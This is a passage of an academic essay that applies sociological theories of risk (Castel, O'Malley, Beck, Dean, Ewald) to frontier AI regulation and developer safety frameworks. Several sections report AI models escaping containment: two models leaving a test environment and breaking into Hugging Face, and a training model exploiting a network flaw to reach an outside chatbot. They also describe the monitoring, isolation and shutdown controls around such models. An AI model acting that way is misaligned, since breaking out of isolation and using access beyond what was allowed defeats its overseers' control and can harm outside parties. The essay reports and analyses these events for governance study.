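A company can contest the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*). This requires a capability evaluation, in which testers give the model itself difficult tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and record how well it does.

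Capability evaluation has much in common with the old search for dangerousness. Testers examine models one at a time, looking for a property of each, and the result depends on their skill. The method is also limited by capacity, as the asylums were. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. With tens of models to consider, the unit has good reason to use a number to choose which ones to look at first.

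Testers can safely let a model attempt something dangerous, whereas psychiatrists could not let a patient attack someone to see whether he would. A tester can ask a model to break into a computer set up for the purpose, and can repeat the test a hundred times. If the model succeeds, the tester has proved that it has the ability before anyone is harmed. A failure proves less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or an additional tool.

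Castel's paradox also applies to predicting whether a model will do harm outside the test. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Gao Ya 高雅, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Testers might have measured the models' hacking skills beforehand, but only the break-in proved that the models would use them against an outside company. "Dangerousness" therefore fits tests of a model's tendencies better than tests of its capabilities.

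The threshold can also come first and the evaluation second, as GAMIN's priority sheet came before the social worker's visit. But the priority sheet by itself required nothing of the parents, while a company whose model is above the threshold has to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong.

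### Blame for releasing or withholding a model

Castel's argument about blame applies most directly to regulators. If the Commission allows a model that causes a disaster, everyone will know, but if it blocks a harmless one, Europeans will never find out that it was harmless. So far, though, most complaints have been about inaction. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained after the Hugging Face break-in that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. According to Gao, he also urged the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to use its powers more actively. Uuk (2026) noted further criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

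Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office asked companies for information. This is much milder than Castel's reasoning implies, since by that reasoning the Commission should already be blocking models whenever it is in doubt. Three weeks with new powers is too short a time to tell whether his reasoning holds here, but a plausible reason for the restraint is that AI companies can complain about a blocked product and governments listen to them. Asylum patients had no comparable allies, so psychiatrists could confine them with few consequences for themselves.

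Developers face different incentives, because withholding a model costs them revenue. Suppose a release would earn a company 50 million euros but has a 1% chance of causing 10 billion euros of damage, of which the company would pay one billion. The expected damage is 100 million euros, twice what the company would earn, but the company's expected share is only 10 million, so on average it gains by releasing the model. A developer that holds back may also look foolish if a rival releases a similar model and nothing happens, whereas psychiatrists rarely faced such comparisons. Fear of blame still encourages caution, especially at a company that a single scandal could ruin, but Castel's mechanism gives much less reason to expect excessive caution from developers than from regulators.

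Better records could reduce this imbalance. Nobody can prove that a particular confined patient was harmless, but researchers can follow similar patients after release and count how many attack someone. Regulators have too few comparable AI models for such a study, and developers keep changing them.

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

The AI Act restricts the use of Castel's technique on people. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban exists because authorities should judge people on what they have actually done. The ban covers both methods Castel distinguished, since profiling relies on recorded traits and a personality assessment looks for something within the individual.

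The word "solely" limits the ban. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, though the system then counts as high-risk and must meet stricter requirements. They may also predict crime by neighbourhood if they don't profile individuals, which is close to what Morel wanted to do with the poor. Under the Commission's guidelines, any further element in the assessment must be real and substantial, so adding a token one doesn't avoid the ban.

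CNIL had to make the same kind of distinction in 1981. It accepted that GAMIN's priority sheet could count as a profile under the French data law of 1978, but found no breach of the article on profiles, because the sheet was only one element in the doctor's decision. It objected to the system on other grounds. A rule against relying solely on a profile would not have stopped GAMIN, and it may not stop police from using a system whose results officers nearly always accept.

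Such predictions can go wrong on a large scale. The Future of Privacy Forum cites OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year, and the justice ministry told the service to correct it or stop using it. About a year after the AI Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the Forum knew of no authority that had announced action to enforce them.

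## O'Malley on uncertainty and on making AI developers responsible for risk

In *Risk, power and crime prevention*, the criminologist Pat O'Malley (1992) argues that political programmes largely determine where governments use risk techniques and what form the techniques take. He rejects the explanation that systems like GAMIN spread because they worked better than what came before. He later added that governments also rely on "uncertainty", meaning judging the future from experience and foresight, without statistics. Both ideas apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because legislators mostly expect these companies to foresee and control the dangers of their own products.

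### Why risk techniques spread

O'Malley was replying to scholars such as Jonathan Simon, who thought actuarial methods were displacing discipline because they were more efficient. A speed bump, for example, costs less than teaching every driver to be careful, and it leaves drivers no one to argue with. On this view, techniques of government evolve, and those that achieve the most control for the least money and resistance survive.

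O'Malley pointed out that the rise of neo-conservatism had instead curtailed or altered many programmes based on risk models and expanded those based on punishment and discipline. A policy's efficiency also depends on its aim. A minister who wants fewer burglaries at the lowest cost may choose better street lighting, while one who wants burglars to get what they deserve will choose prison, and each can call the other's policy wasteful.

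O'Malley and Hutchinson's later comparison of fire and crime prevention, *Reinventing prevention* (2007), gives this argument some historical support. They found that risk-based fire prevention was largely in place by about 1900, because insurers and others had a common interest in protecting property. Risk-based crime prevention came much later, although inspecting a warehouse for weak locks was as easy as inspecting it for fire hazards. They attribute its eventual adoption to neoliberal government and the insurance industry. This counts against the idea that a useful technique spreads by itself. But insurers presumably promoted fire prevention because it reduced their claims, so efficiency did matter when somebody had money at stake.

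### The prudent householder

O'Malley uses the term "prudentialism" for arrangements that make individuals responsible for foreseeing and managing their own risks. In his example, a householder buys private insurance, fits good locks and watches the street, whereas an earlier generation might have left burglary to the police. Under social insurance, the state spreads losses across a large population and gives its members a right to compensation. In a volume he edited, O'Malley describes a growing emphasis on private arrangements in health, employment and old age, and a new respect for people who take risks in business.

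Private and social insurance can use the same arithmetic. Suppose a burglary costs £2,000, and half the insured households have a 1% chance of one each year while the other half have a 5% chance. Their expected losses are £20 and £100 a year. A fund that charges everyone the same needs £60 from each household, while an insurer that prices each household separately charges £20 or £100.

One of the households at 5% spends £150 on locks, which reduce its chance of a burglary to 3% and its expected loss to £60. If the insurer prices households separately, the owner saves £40 a year and recovers the cost of the locks in under four years. In the common fund, the £40 is shared among 1,000 households, so each saves four pence. Separate pricing gives people a reason to be careful, but households in a rough neighbourhood pay five times as much, and a tenant there may not be allowed to change the door.

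Writers in the field call this kind of shift "responsibilization", meaning that a person or organisation becomes answerable for a risk that a public body might have managed. O'Malley noticed that it was compatible with harsher punishment. A government that believes people can choose whether to take precautions and whether to steal can recommend locks to householders and also imprison burglars for longer.

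### Governing through uncertainty

Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to measure. O'Malley's *Risk, Uncertainty and Government* (2004) treats uncertainty as a separate technique of government, used alongside statistical risk. Governments that use it require people to look ahead and to bear the consequences if they don't.

In the law of negligence, for example, a court deciding whether a shopkeeper should have cleared ice from the step asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen. It doesn't need the accident rate for icy steps. O'Malley connects such rules with what the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "the disposition to look forward", and describes foresight as a liberal duty. Nineteenth-century authorities tried to instil the same habit in the poor by much more disciplinary means.

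Contracts also govern through uncertainty. A merchant who agrees in March to deliver wheat in September at a fixed price can't know what wheat will cost by then, but the law still holds the merchant to the bargain. O'Malley's article *Uncertain subjects* extends the point to enterprise. Statistical methods assume that the future will resemble the past, so they are a poor guide for someone trying to sell something nobody has sold before.

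Even insurers have long relied on estimates made without statistics. In *Governmentality and the analysis of risk*, O'Malley also warns against treating risk and uncertainty as simple opposites, since two systems that both use statistics may differ greatly. Social insurance and a parole board's scoring system, for instance, have very different effects on the people they cover.

Frontier developers are in much the same position as the merchant. Legislators have no accident rate to go by, so they ask what a developer could reasonably have foreseen. California's statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk.

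### Who defines the risk, who accepts it and who checks

Developers began to publish safety frameworks in 2023, before any law required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what these frameworks share. Developers typically name the dangerous capabilities they will test for, commit to halting deployment or development if such a capability appears before adequate safeguards are in place, and say who will oversee the process.

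OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. The company won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company thus defines the risk, decides how much to accept and does most of the checking.

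Legislators have since built on this model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. The European code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

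| Arrangement | Who defines the risk | Who sets the tolerable level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership | A board committee and some outside testers |
| EU code of practice | The code names four risks, and the company looks for others | The company, which must give reasons | The EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 | California's legislature | The company | The state's attorney general; an emergency-services office receives incident reports |
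| RAISE Act | New York's legislature | The company | The attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |

The four risks in the European code are chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. California defines a catastrophe by its size. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework for complying with these laws sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, which closely follows the Californian statute. The company's Preparedness Framework sets much higher thresholds of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

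None of these laws limits how probable a catastrophe may be. California's legislature decided that 50 deaths from one incident would be a catastrophe, but a developer may decide whether to accept a 1% chance of one or a 0.001% chance, so long as it publishes its method and follows it. The developer can change the method if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that has to publish a framework.

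In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that went further than California's law. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court judge the level of risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without the prohibition. O'Malley would look for this kind of change, since politicians altered the technique before anyone could find out how well the stricter version worked.

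### OpenAI's controls in November 2026

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI set out its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company distinguishes three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet count on a model to behave as intended. It trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of this isolation. Staff then use each model in their normal work, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. After releasing a model, OpenAI investigates suspicious users, sometimes by comparing several accounts.

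OpenAI tightened these rules after two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In a smaller incident on 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its systems now automatically stop a job if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and can end a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

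All this is closer to O'Malley's uncertainty than to Ewald's insurance. OpenAI's engineers imagine ways in which a barrier could fail, test them, and add another barrier in case they have missed something. They don't calculate the yearly chance of an escape. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described proper safety cases (structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use) as "an aspirational north star". The company is writing the guidelines for these safety cases itself.

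OpenAI also largely decides what the public learns. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. But METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research wrote their own reports on the July break-in, and some developers now let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### Should developers manage the risks they create?

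The best argument for this arrangement is that developers know their models much better than any regulator does. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum defend what they call management-based regulation, which requires a firm to identify its risks, write a plan to control them, follow it and keep it up to date. Regulators or auditors can inspect the paperwork. Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed rules suit AI badly because the same model may write code, give medical advice and run a customer-service desk, and because developers keep changing it.

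Coglianese and Crum also show how a fixed rule can fail. If a regulator forbids developers to use data on race, a model may still discriminate by postcode, and the ban may prevent the developers from finding out. A management rule would instead require developers to look for discrimination and deal with it. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night. They suggest an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing after dark.

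The approach has worked elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan for prevention, and fewer foodborne illnesses after similar rules for food producers. They add that good results are never guaranteed. The evidence is also a poor guide to AI catastrophes. Officials can count cases of food poisoning to check whether the plans are working, but an AI developer may go ten years without a disaster whether its plan is excellent or useless.

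This makes the developer's choice of a tolerable risk hard to challenge, even though the developer would pay for only part of the damage from a catastrophe. Its managers may also, in good faith, interpret a new duty to suit their existing routines. A developer sees only its own products, so it may miss a danger that arises when customers combine its model with another developer's.

The objections are stronger against letting developers set the tolerable level of risk than against having them do the work of managing it. Only OpenAI's engineers can redesign OpenAI's training network, but a legislature could set how reliable the network must be, or require a regulator's approval before a risky training run. Coglianese and Crum themselves would let regulators approve a firm's plan if its system has caused trouble before. The AI Act also leaves much of the assessment to the companies it regulates,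 but the AI Office can question a company's reasons, though its small staff may not have time to do so.

### Direct command in June 2026

The United States government showed in June 2026 that it could also give orders. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of the most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, but after weeks of internal conflict the White House cut this to 30 days and made it voluntary. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that national security agencies were to build a classified test of a model's hacking skills, and that a developer could then ask whether its unreleased model fell under the framework. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

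Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable and its sister model Mythos from the public until 1 July. The ban's legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that in May 2025 the Trump administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for AI model weights.

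On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration approved a broad launch in July and completed its framework in August without publishing it.

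In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles represent one opinion. But others had reached the same view in June, among them Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much further to the right than the Center for American Progress. Their description seems correct for June and July, when developers in practice needed permission. It is harder to say what developers need now, because Conner found it unclear which models the framework covers. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain information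 about the framework.

These events weaken the claim that governments deal with frontier developers through responsibilization. In June and July, federal officials decided whether a model was safe enough to release, a decision that California leaves to the developer. But the officials still depended on the companies for information. Concern about Mythos began when Anthropic announced what the model could do, and OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch.

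O'Malley's broader thesis is easier to defend, since he had already described governments that combined prudence with punishment. The White House kept one risk technique, cut it down and overrode it within two weeks, which was hardly long enough for officials to learn that it was inefficient. But the thesis is difficult to test because it accommodates both delegation and command. It would be weakened if governments with very different politics kept adopting the same technique, and to some extent they have. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework to explain how it meets both California's law and the European code.

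### A householder with a say in the rules

The most likely reason for that similarity is that legislators in both places borrowed from frameworks the developers had already written. O'Malley's householder had no such influence. The insurer set the premium and decided which locks counted, and the householder could only accept or refuse the policy. OpenAI, by contrast, says it will work with other leading developers on industry standards "with or without government support". Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 and, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. A company that asks for limits on itself may be sincere, but it may also expect those limits to suit it better than they suit its rivals.

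Governments also probably did not hand these risks over to developers, because no public body had ever managed the risks of frontier models. Prudentialism, by contrast, replaced protection that welfare states had provided. Here "responsibilization" means only that governments left the job with companies that already had the staff and machines to do it. That is still a political choice, because legislators could have created a licensing agency, as they did for nuclear power.

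The biggest difference is who suffers the loss. A householder who buys a cheap lock is the one who gets burgled, so householders have reason to take precautions without much government pressure. Like the mine owner before 1898, a frontier developer manages a risk that falls mainly on others, in its case people who have no contract with it. It will take enough care on their behalf only if regulators, courts or liability insurers make carelessness expensive.

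## Beck's incalculable dangers and Dean's reply

A court or an insurer can make carelessness expensive only if it can establish what the damage costs and who caused it. In *Risk Society* (1986, English edition 1992), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) argued that nobody can establish either for the worst dangers of modern industry. Mitchell Dean replied that Beck had mistaken the failure of a particular technique for a property of the danger itself.

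In the preface, Beck presents the book as projective social theory "without any methodological safeguards", not as empirical research. He compares himself to someone in the early nineteenth century trying to make out the industrial age while still surrounded by feudal farming. The book is therefore best read as a hypothesis about where industrial societies were heading.

### Dangers without limits

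Beck argues that insurers played a large part in the success of industry. Factories had always produced harm along with goods. As Chantraine and Cauchie summarise his argument, insurance made it possible to predict this harm and pay for it, which helped people accept it as a necessary part of progress. But insurance also encouraged businesses to take bigger risks, and eventually they took risks that it could not cover. Beck listed four things the old system had depended on: compensation, limitation, security and calculation.

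A fire at a Victorian cotton mill had all four features. It burned out within a day or two and destroyed only certain buildings, which money could replace. The town could keep a fire brigade ready, and the insurer had records of fires at other mills. In Beck's account, a reactor meltdown has none of these features. Radiation crosses borders and may harm people not yet born. Money cannot bring back the dead or clean a contaminated valley. No emergency service can fully prepare for the worst case, and too few meltdowns have occurred to estimate their rate reliably.

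Beck (1986) contrasts such dangers with the personal risks that Columbus accepted when he sailed. Nuclear fission and stored radioactive waste threaten people who never accepted the risk. He adds that people had destroyed forests for centuries by felling them, but now pollution from other countries was killing trees in Norway and Sweden, which had hardly any heavily polluting industry of their own.

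The lecture *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006) extends the point from geography to time and responsibility. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for so long that nobody can say when its effects will end. The chains of cause and effect in a financial crisis are too long to reliably identify who caused it.

Beck's best example of incalculability, also from the lecture, is the coolant CFC. Chemists had known it for about 45 years when Rowland and Molina suggested in 1974 that it destroyed the ozone layer. No statistician in 1930 could have estimated the damage, because nobody knew it was possible. (Beck conflates ozone loss with global warming, which is largely a separate problem, but the mistake doesn't undermine his argument.) He cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for assigning any probability to the price of copper twenty years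 ahead.

Governments have to decide whether to act even when they cannot calculate the danger. Beck's example is the 2003 Iraq War, which the United States and its allies fought at least partly to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, without knowing whether terrorists would get any. He adds that a government that does nothing also acts in ignorance, since it relies on the danger not existing.

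By Beck's practical test, a society has entered this condition when private insurers will not cover its most dangerous enterprises. He called a risk society an uninsured society. The test is attractive because insurers have money at stake. If a company's engineers say that a plant is safe but no insurer will cover the worst accident there, Beck would believe the insurers.

### Organised irresponsibility

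Beck thought that institutions hide these dangers, often without anyone lying. He called this "organised irresponsibility", meaning that many organisations contribute to a danger but none can be held responsible under the rules for proving blame. For example, if 200 foreign factories each supply half a per cent of the pollution that kills a Norwegian forest, each factory's operator can truthfully tell a court that the trees would have died even without its share. If every operator also keeps within its legal limit, the forest's owner has nobody to sue.

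The outcome depends on who decides what counts as a risk and as proof of one. Beck compared this power to the ownership of factories in Marx's theory, and thought that governments and large companies used it to define risks for other people. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne give an example in their introduction to Beck's book. When British farm workers complained that herbicides were making them ill, the government consulted a committee of mostly toxicologists, who studied the laboratory literature and found no risk. The workers came back with more medical cases. The committee again found no danger, but added that this assumed the herbicides were made and used correctly.

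The committee had calculated the risk of correct use, which the workers knew was rare. Instructions got lost, the right sprayers were often unavailable, protective clothing was poor, and farms sprayed in unsuitable weather to get the job done.

According to Beck, experiences like this turn scientists, companies and governments from trustees into suspects. People still depend on them, because no one can see or smell most of these dangers. With genetically modified food, for example, he says the authorities leave the decision to the "responsible consumer", who cannot judge the long-term effects.

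Organised irresponsibility is the more convincing half of Beck's thesis, but it does not depend on dangers being incalculable. Somebody could have compared illness among the farm workers with illness among similar workers who did not spray, but the committee looked at other evidence. Governmentality writers study this kind of choice, so Beck and his critics are closer here than either side usually admits.

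### Dean's reply

Dean's reply, *Risk, calculable and incalculable* (1999), is a chapter in a collection on risk and culture. An earlier version appeared in the German journal *Soziale Welt* (Dean 1998). For Dean, as for Ewald, risk is a way of putting events into calculable form, so an incalculable risk is a contradiction in terms. He therefore argues that we cannot contrast a society whose risks were largely calculable with a later one whose risks have become largely incalculable.

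Dean adds that a risk matters because of how people use it. The accident rate of young male drivers, for example, can justify a higher premium, a lower speed limit or a lesson at school, and each affects the drivers differently.

Chantraine and Cauchie develop the criticism in three ways. They call Beck a realist because he claims to know which risks are the true ones, and they call his approach uniform because he treats every risk as the same sort of thing. They also call it totalising because he explains all risks with a single story about modernity. In that story modernisation seems to drive itself, which leaves out the people who devised particular calculations for particular ends. O'Malley (2008), in *Governmentality and Risk*, likewise objects that Beck treats risk as a single thing. A pregnant woman offered a genetic test and a traveller who matches a terrorist profile are both "at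 risk" in some sense, but the authorities want very different things from them.

Dean separates four types of risk in his book on governmentality, and smoking can illustrate them all:

- **Insurance risk.** A life insurer counts deaths among smokers, charges them more and pays their heirs.
- **Epidemiological risk.** Health officials count deaths in a whole population and try to lower the rate, without compensating anyone.
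- **Case-management risk.** A midwife asks a pregnant woman how much she smokes, reads her notes and decides how often to see her. This relies on judging one person, as the old search for dangerousness did.
- **Comprehensive risk.** A national programme combines the other methods, for instance by screening every pregnancy for recorded risk factors and sending some women to a specialist. GAMIN worked in much this way.

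The way a risk is calculated does not determine how governments respond to it. Yang, Mamudu and Mackey (2020), in *Governing Noncommunicable Diseases Through Political Rationality and Technologies of Government*, analysed 49 documents, mostly from the World Health Organization and the United Nations, on illnesses such as cancer and diabetes. The documents mainly described these illnesses in terms of risk, and governments had agreed targets such as cutting premature deaths by 25% and tobacco use by 30%. But the measures proposed against tobacco relied mostly on regulation and on training people in better habits, and did not depend on an insurance pool.

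Dean would therefore ask anyone who calls a danger incalculable which technique they have tried, and for what purpose.

### Can every technique fail?

Consider a reactor whose main cooling pump fails once in 100 years. Each of two backup pumps then has a 1 in 100 chance of not starting. If the pumps fail independently, the reactor loses all cooling once in

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 years.

If a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would cost €100 billion, the expected cost is €100,000 a year. An engineer can use this figure to decide whether another pump is worth buying. An insurer can do much less with it, because there are far too few reactors for premiums of that size to add up to €100 billion. An official planning an evacuation can ignore the probability and work from the wind and the number of people living nearby. The accident is therefore calculable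 for the engineer and the official, but hardly at all for the insurer.

The example also shows that Beck's four conditions are separate, since a loss may be too big for anyone to pay and still have a definite probability. The philosophers Campbell and Currie, in *Against Beck* (2006), accuse him of distorting the use of probability in risk analysis and misunderstanding some basics of the insurance industry. At the very least, he concludes too easily that a risk is incalculable because nobody could pay for the loss.

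But Beck can object that the calculation assumes the pumps fail independently. A flood might stop all three at once, and the reactor would then lose cooling as often as such floods occur, perhaps once in 1,000 years. Further techniques help only if somebody has imagined what could go wrong, and an engineer who never thought of floods would have no reason to doubt the original answer.

Lash and Wynne describe a case where the calculation itself failed. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium down on the sheep farms of Cumbria in northern England, and it stayed there far longer than scientists had predicted. Many farmers began to suspect that some of it came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. The scientists were confident they could tell the two sources apart, but the farmers had just seen them be confidently wrong about how long the caesium would stay.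 Dean could reply that officials were still able to measure the caesium in each sheep and decide whether anyone should eat it. This would have protected consumers, but farmers still would not have known when their land would recover.

Beck's strongest answer is that CFCs damaged the ozone layer for decades before anyone represented the damage in any form. Dean does not deny that such things happen, but under his definition they are not called "risk", which does not address the damage itself. The definition also covers bad calculations, because an official who writes "likelihood: 2 out of 5" on a form has made an event calculable even if the 2 is a guess. Dean's approach is useful for explaining what the official can now do with the form, but it does not help determine whether 2 is the right number.

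Beck and Dean's disagreement is partly just about words. In *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties*, Beck reserves "risks" for uncertainties that actuaries can measure and insurers can cover. He uses "manufactured uncertainties" for dangers that arise from human decisions and can't be measured or insured in this way. In these terms, his thesis would be that industrial societies increasingly create dangers that nobody can turn into risks. The thesis may be false, but it is consistent with Dean's definition of risk, so that definition cannot refute it.

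Beck moved towards Dean in another way. In the 2006 lecture he says that risk is the anticipation of catastrophe, and that without the media and other means of picturing the future "risks are nothing at all". He considers it irrelevant whether people are objectively safer than before, because an anticipated disaster forces governments to act either way. In 2006, for example, British police stopped a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and within three months the European Union restricted liquids in cabin baggage. Beck's position fits awkwardly with his realism, and gives some support to Campbell and Currie's complaint that he confuses risk with the perception of risk.

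Beck's claim that such dangers are incalculable "in principle" is also too strong. Sickness once seemed incalculable too, and after 1974 scientists could study what CFCs did. Beck needs only the weaker claim that calculation sometimes comes after the damage, which is much easier to defend and still describes a serious problem.

### One client or every user

AI models can cause both losses that are easy to insure and the kind that worried Beck. Suppose that 5,000 accountancy firms, each with 40 clients, prepare tax returns with the same model, and that a client has to pay €20,000 in penalties when the model misreads an invoice. If each firm has a 2% chance of one such mistake in a year, and the mistakes are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing €2 million in total. It can cover them by charging each firm €400 plus expenses. Beck would call this an ordinary risk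 of industrial society and Dean would call it an insurance risk, so they would not disagree about this case.

Now suppose the developer releases an update that misapplies a tax rule in every return. Nobody has a rate for such updates, and the penalty across all 200,000 clients totals €4 billion, or 2,000 years of those premiums.

Beck would say that this failure is an incalculable danger if no private insurer will cover it. He would also expect everyone involved to have an excuse. The developer's contract required the firms to check the output, the firms reply that checking every line would have defeated the purpose of using the model, and the regulator finds that the developer followed its own procedures.

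Dean would say that pooling has failed, because all the policyholders claim at once, and that "incalculable" means no more than this. An insurer can add up the sums at stake and cap its total payment at €50 million without knowing the probability of a bad update. The developer can run each update on 10,000 old returns with known answers. A flaw that affects one return in 1,000 would then escape notice with a probability of

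0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000, if the old returns are typical of the new ones. The developer can also release the update to 50 firms first, which limits the loss to €40 million if somebody discovers the error before the other firms get it.

Beck has a reply to each of these. The cap protects the insurer and leaves the clients with €3.95 billion of the loss. Old returns cannot reveal a mistake about a rule that took effect this year. A tax office may take two years to discover the error in the first 50 firms, and by then the developer will have sent the update to everyone.

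Dean's argument is still more convincing here. The damage is financial, the victims are all on file, and the tax office could waive the penalties. Beck's description would fit much better if the model recommended drug doses in hospitals and the flaw stayed hidden for several years. Money would not compensate the patients who died, and doctors might be unable to say which deaths the model had caused. A failure that reaches every user therefore becomes one of Beck's dangers only when nobody can find, stop or repair the damage in time.

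### What insurers could settle

Beck's insurance test avoids the argument about definitions, because anyone can check whether insurers sell the cover. Ericson and Doyle (2004) found in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism* that terrorism insurance challenged many of Beck's claims about what insurers can cover. They also found the system fragile, because insurers' own decisions created shortages of cover and excluded some people.

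An insurance policy proves little by itself. A policy that pays €50 million towards a €4 billion loss hardly shows that Beck was wrong, and neither does one where the government has promised to pay nearly all of a large claim. Insurers have also long sold cover based on guesswork, so a willing insurer would refute Beck's claim about insurability without showing that anybody had calculated the danger. An insurer's refusal would not refute Dean, as long as engineers or health officials had some other technique that worked.

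The strongest evidence against Beck would be private insurers risking their own capital to cover a substantial share of a loss that strikes everywhere at once, and still offering that cover after paying out for such a loss. If they do this for nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks or the failure of a widely used AI model, he drew the border of the risk society in the wrong place.

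## Precaution and scenario exercises where statistics are missing

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an official told the US Congress that insurers and reinsurers no longer regarded terrorism as an insurable risk. This testimony, reported in *Governing terrorism through risk* (Aradau and van Munster, 2007), seems to confirm Beck's view that such dangers cannot be insured. But governments continued to act against terrorism, with surveillance, detention and war. Governmentality writers therefore reply to Beck that authorities govern by other techniques when they lack the statistics insurance needs. Officials may take precautions on the basis of a suspicion, or they may run scenario exercises, in which they simulate an event that has never happened and plan for the result.

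### Ewald's three regimes

François Ewald put insurance at the centre of his history of modern government but later gave it a smaller place. In *The return of Descartes’s malicious demon*, Ewald (2002) distinguishes three regimes for dealing with insecurity: responsibility, which relies on prudence; solidarity, which relies on insurance; and safety, which relies on precaution. Much of this argument had already appeared in his French essay of 1997, which 柏葉 (2005) summarises in *Ｆ・エヴァルドの予防原則論*.

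Responsibility and solidarity correspond to fault and risk in Ewald's earlier work on accidents. Under responsibility, even the victim of a natural disaster was thought to have failed to foresee it. Solidarity involved prevention as well as compensation. Louis Pasteur's discoveries about infection and engineers who were making machines safer encouraged experts to try to lower the rate of known harms. Experts could prevent only what they understood, so prevention depended on confidence in science. Ewald thinks medical accidents, defective products and global environmental damage shook this confidence in the 1980s.

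Precaution applies when a possible harm is serious and irreversible and scientists are uncertain about it, sometimes even about whether it exists. As Beck argued, either condition makes a harm hard to insure.

Responsibility, solidarity and precaution lead to different treatment of a new drug that may harm the liver. Under responsibility, an injured patient can recover damages only by showing that the maker was at fault. Under solidarity, a fund compensates every injured patient, and doctors use the known rate of injury to decide who should avoid the drug. Under precaution, the regulator suspends the drug after a few unexplained cases, before anyone has worked out a rate or shown that the drug is the cause.

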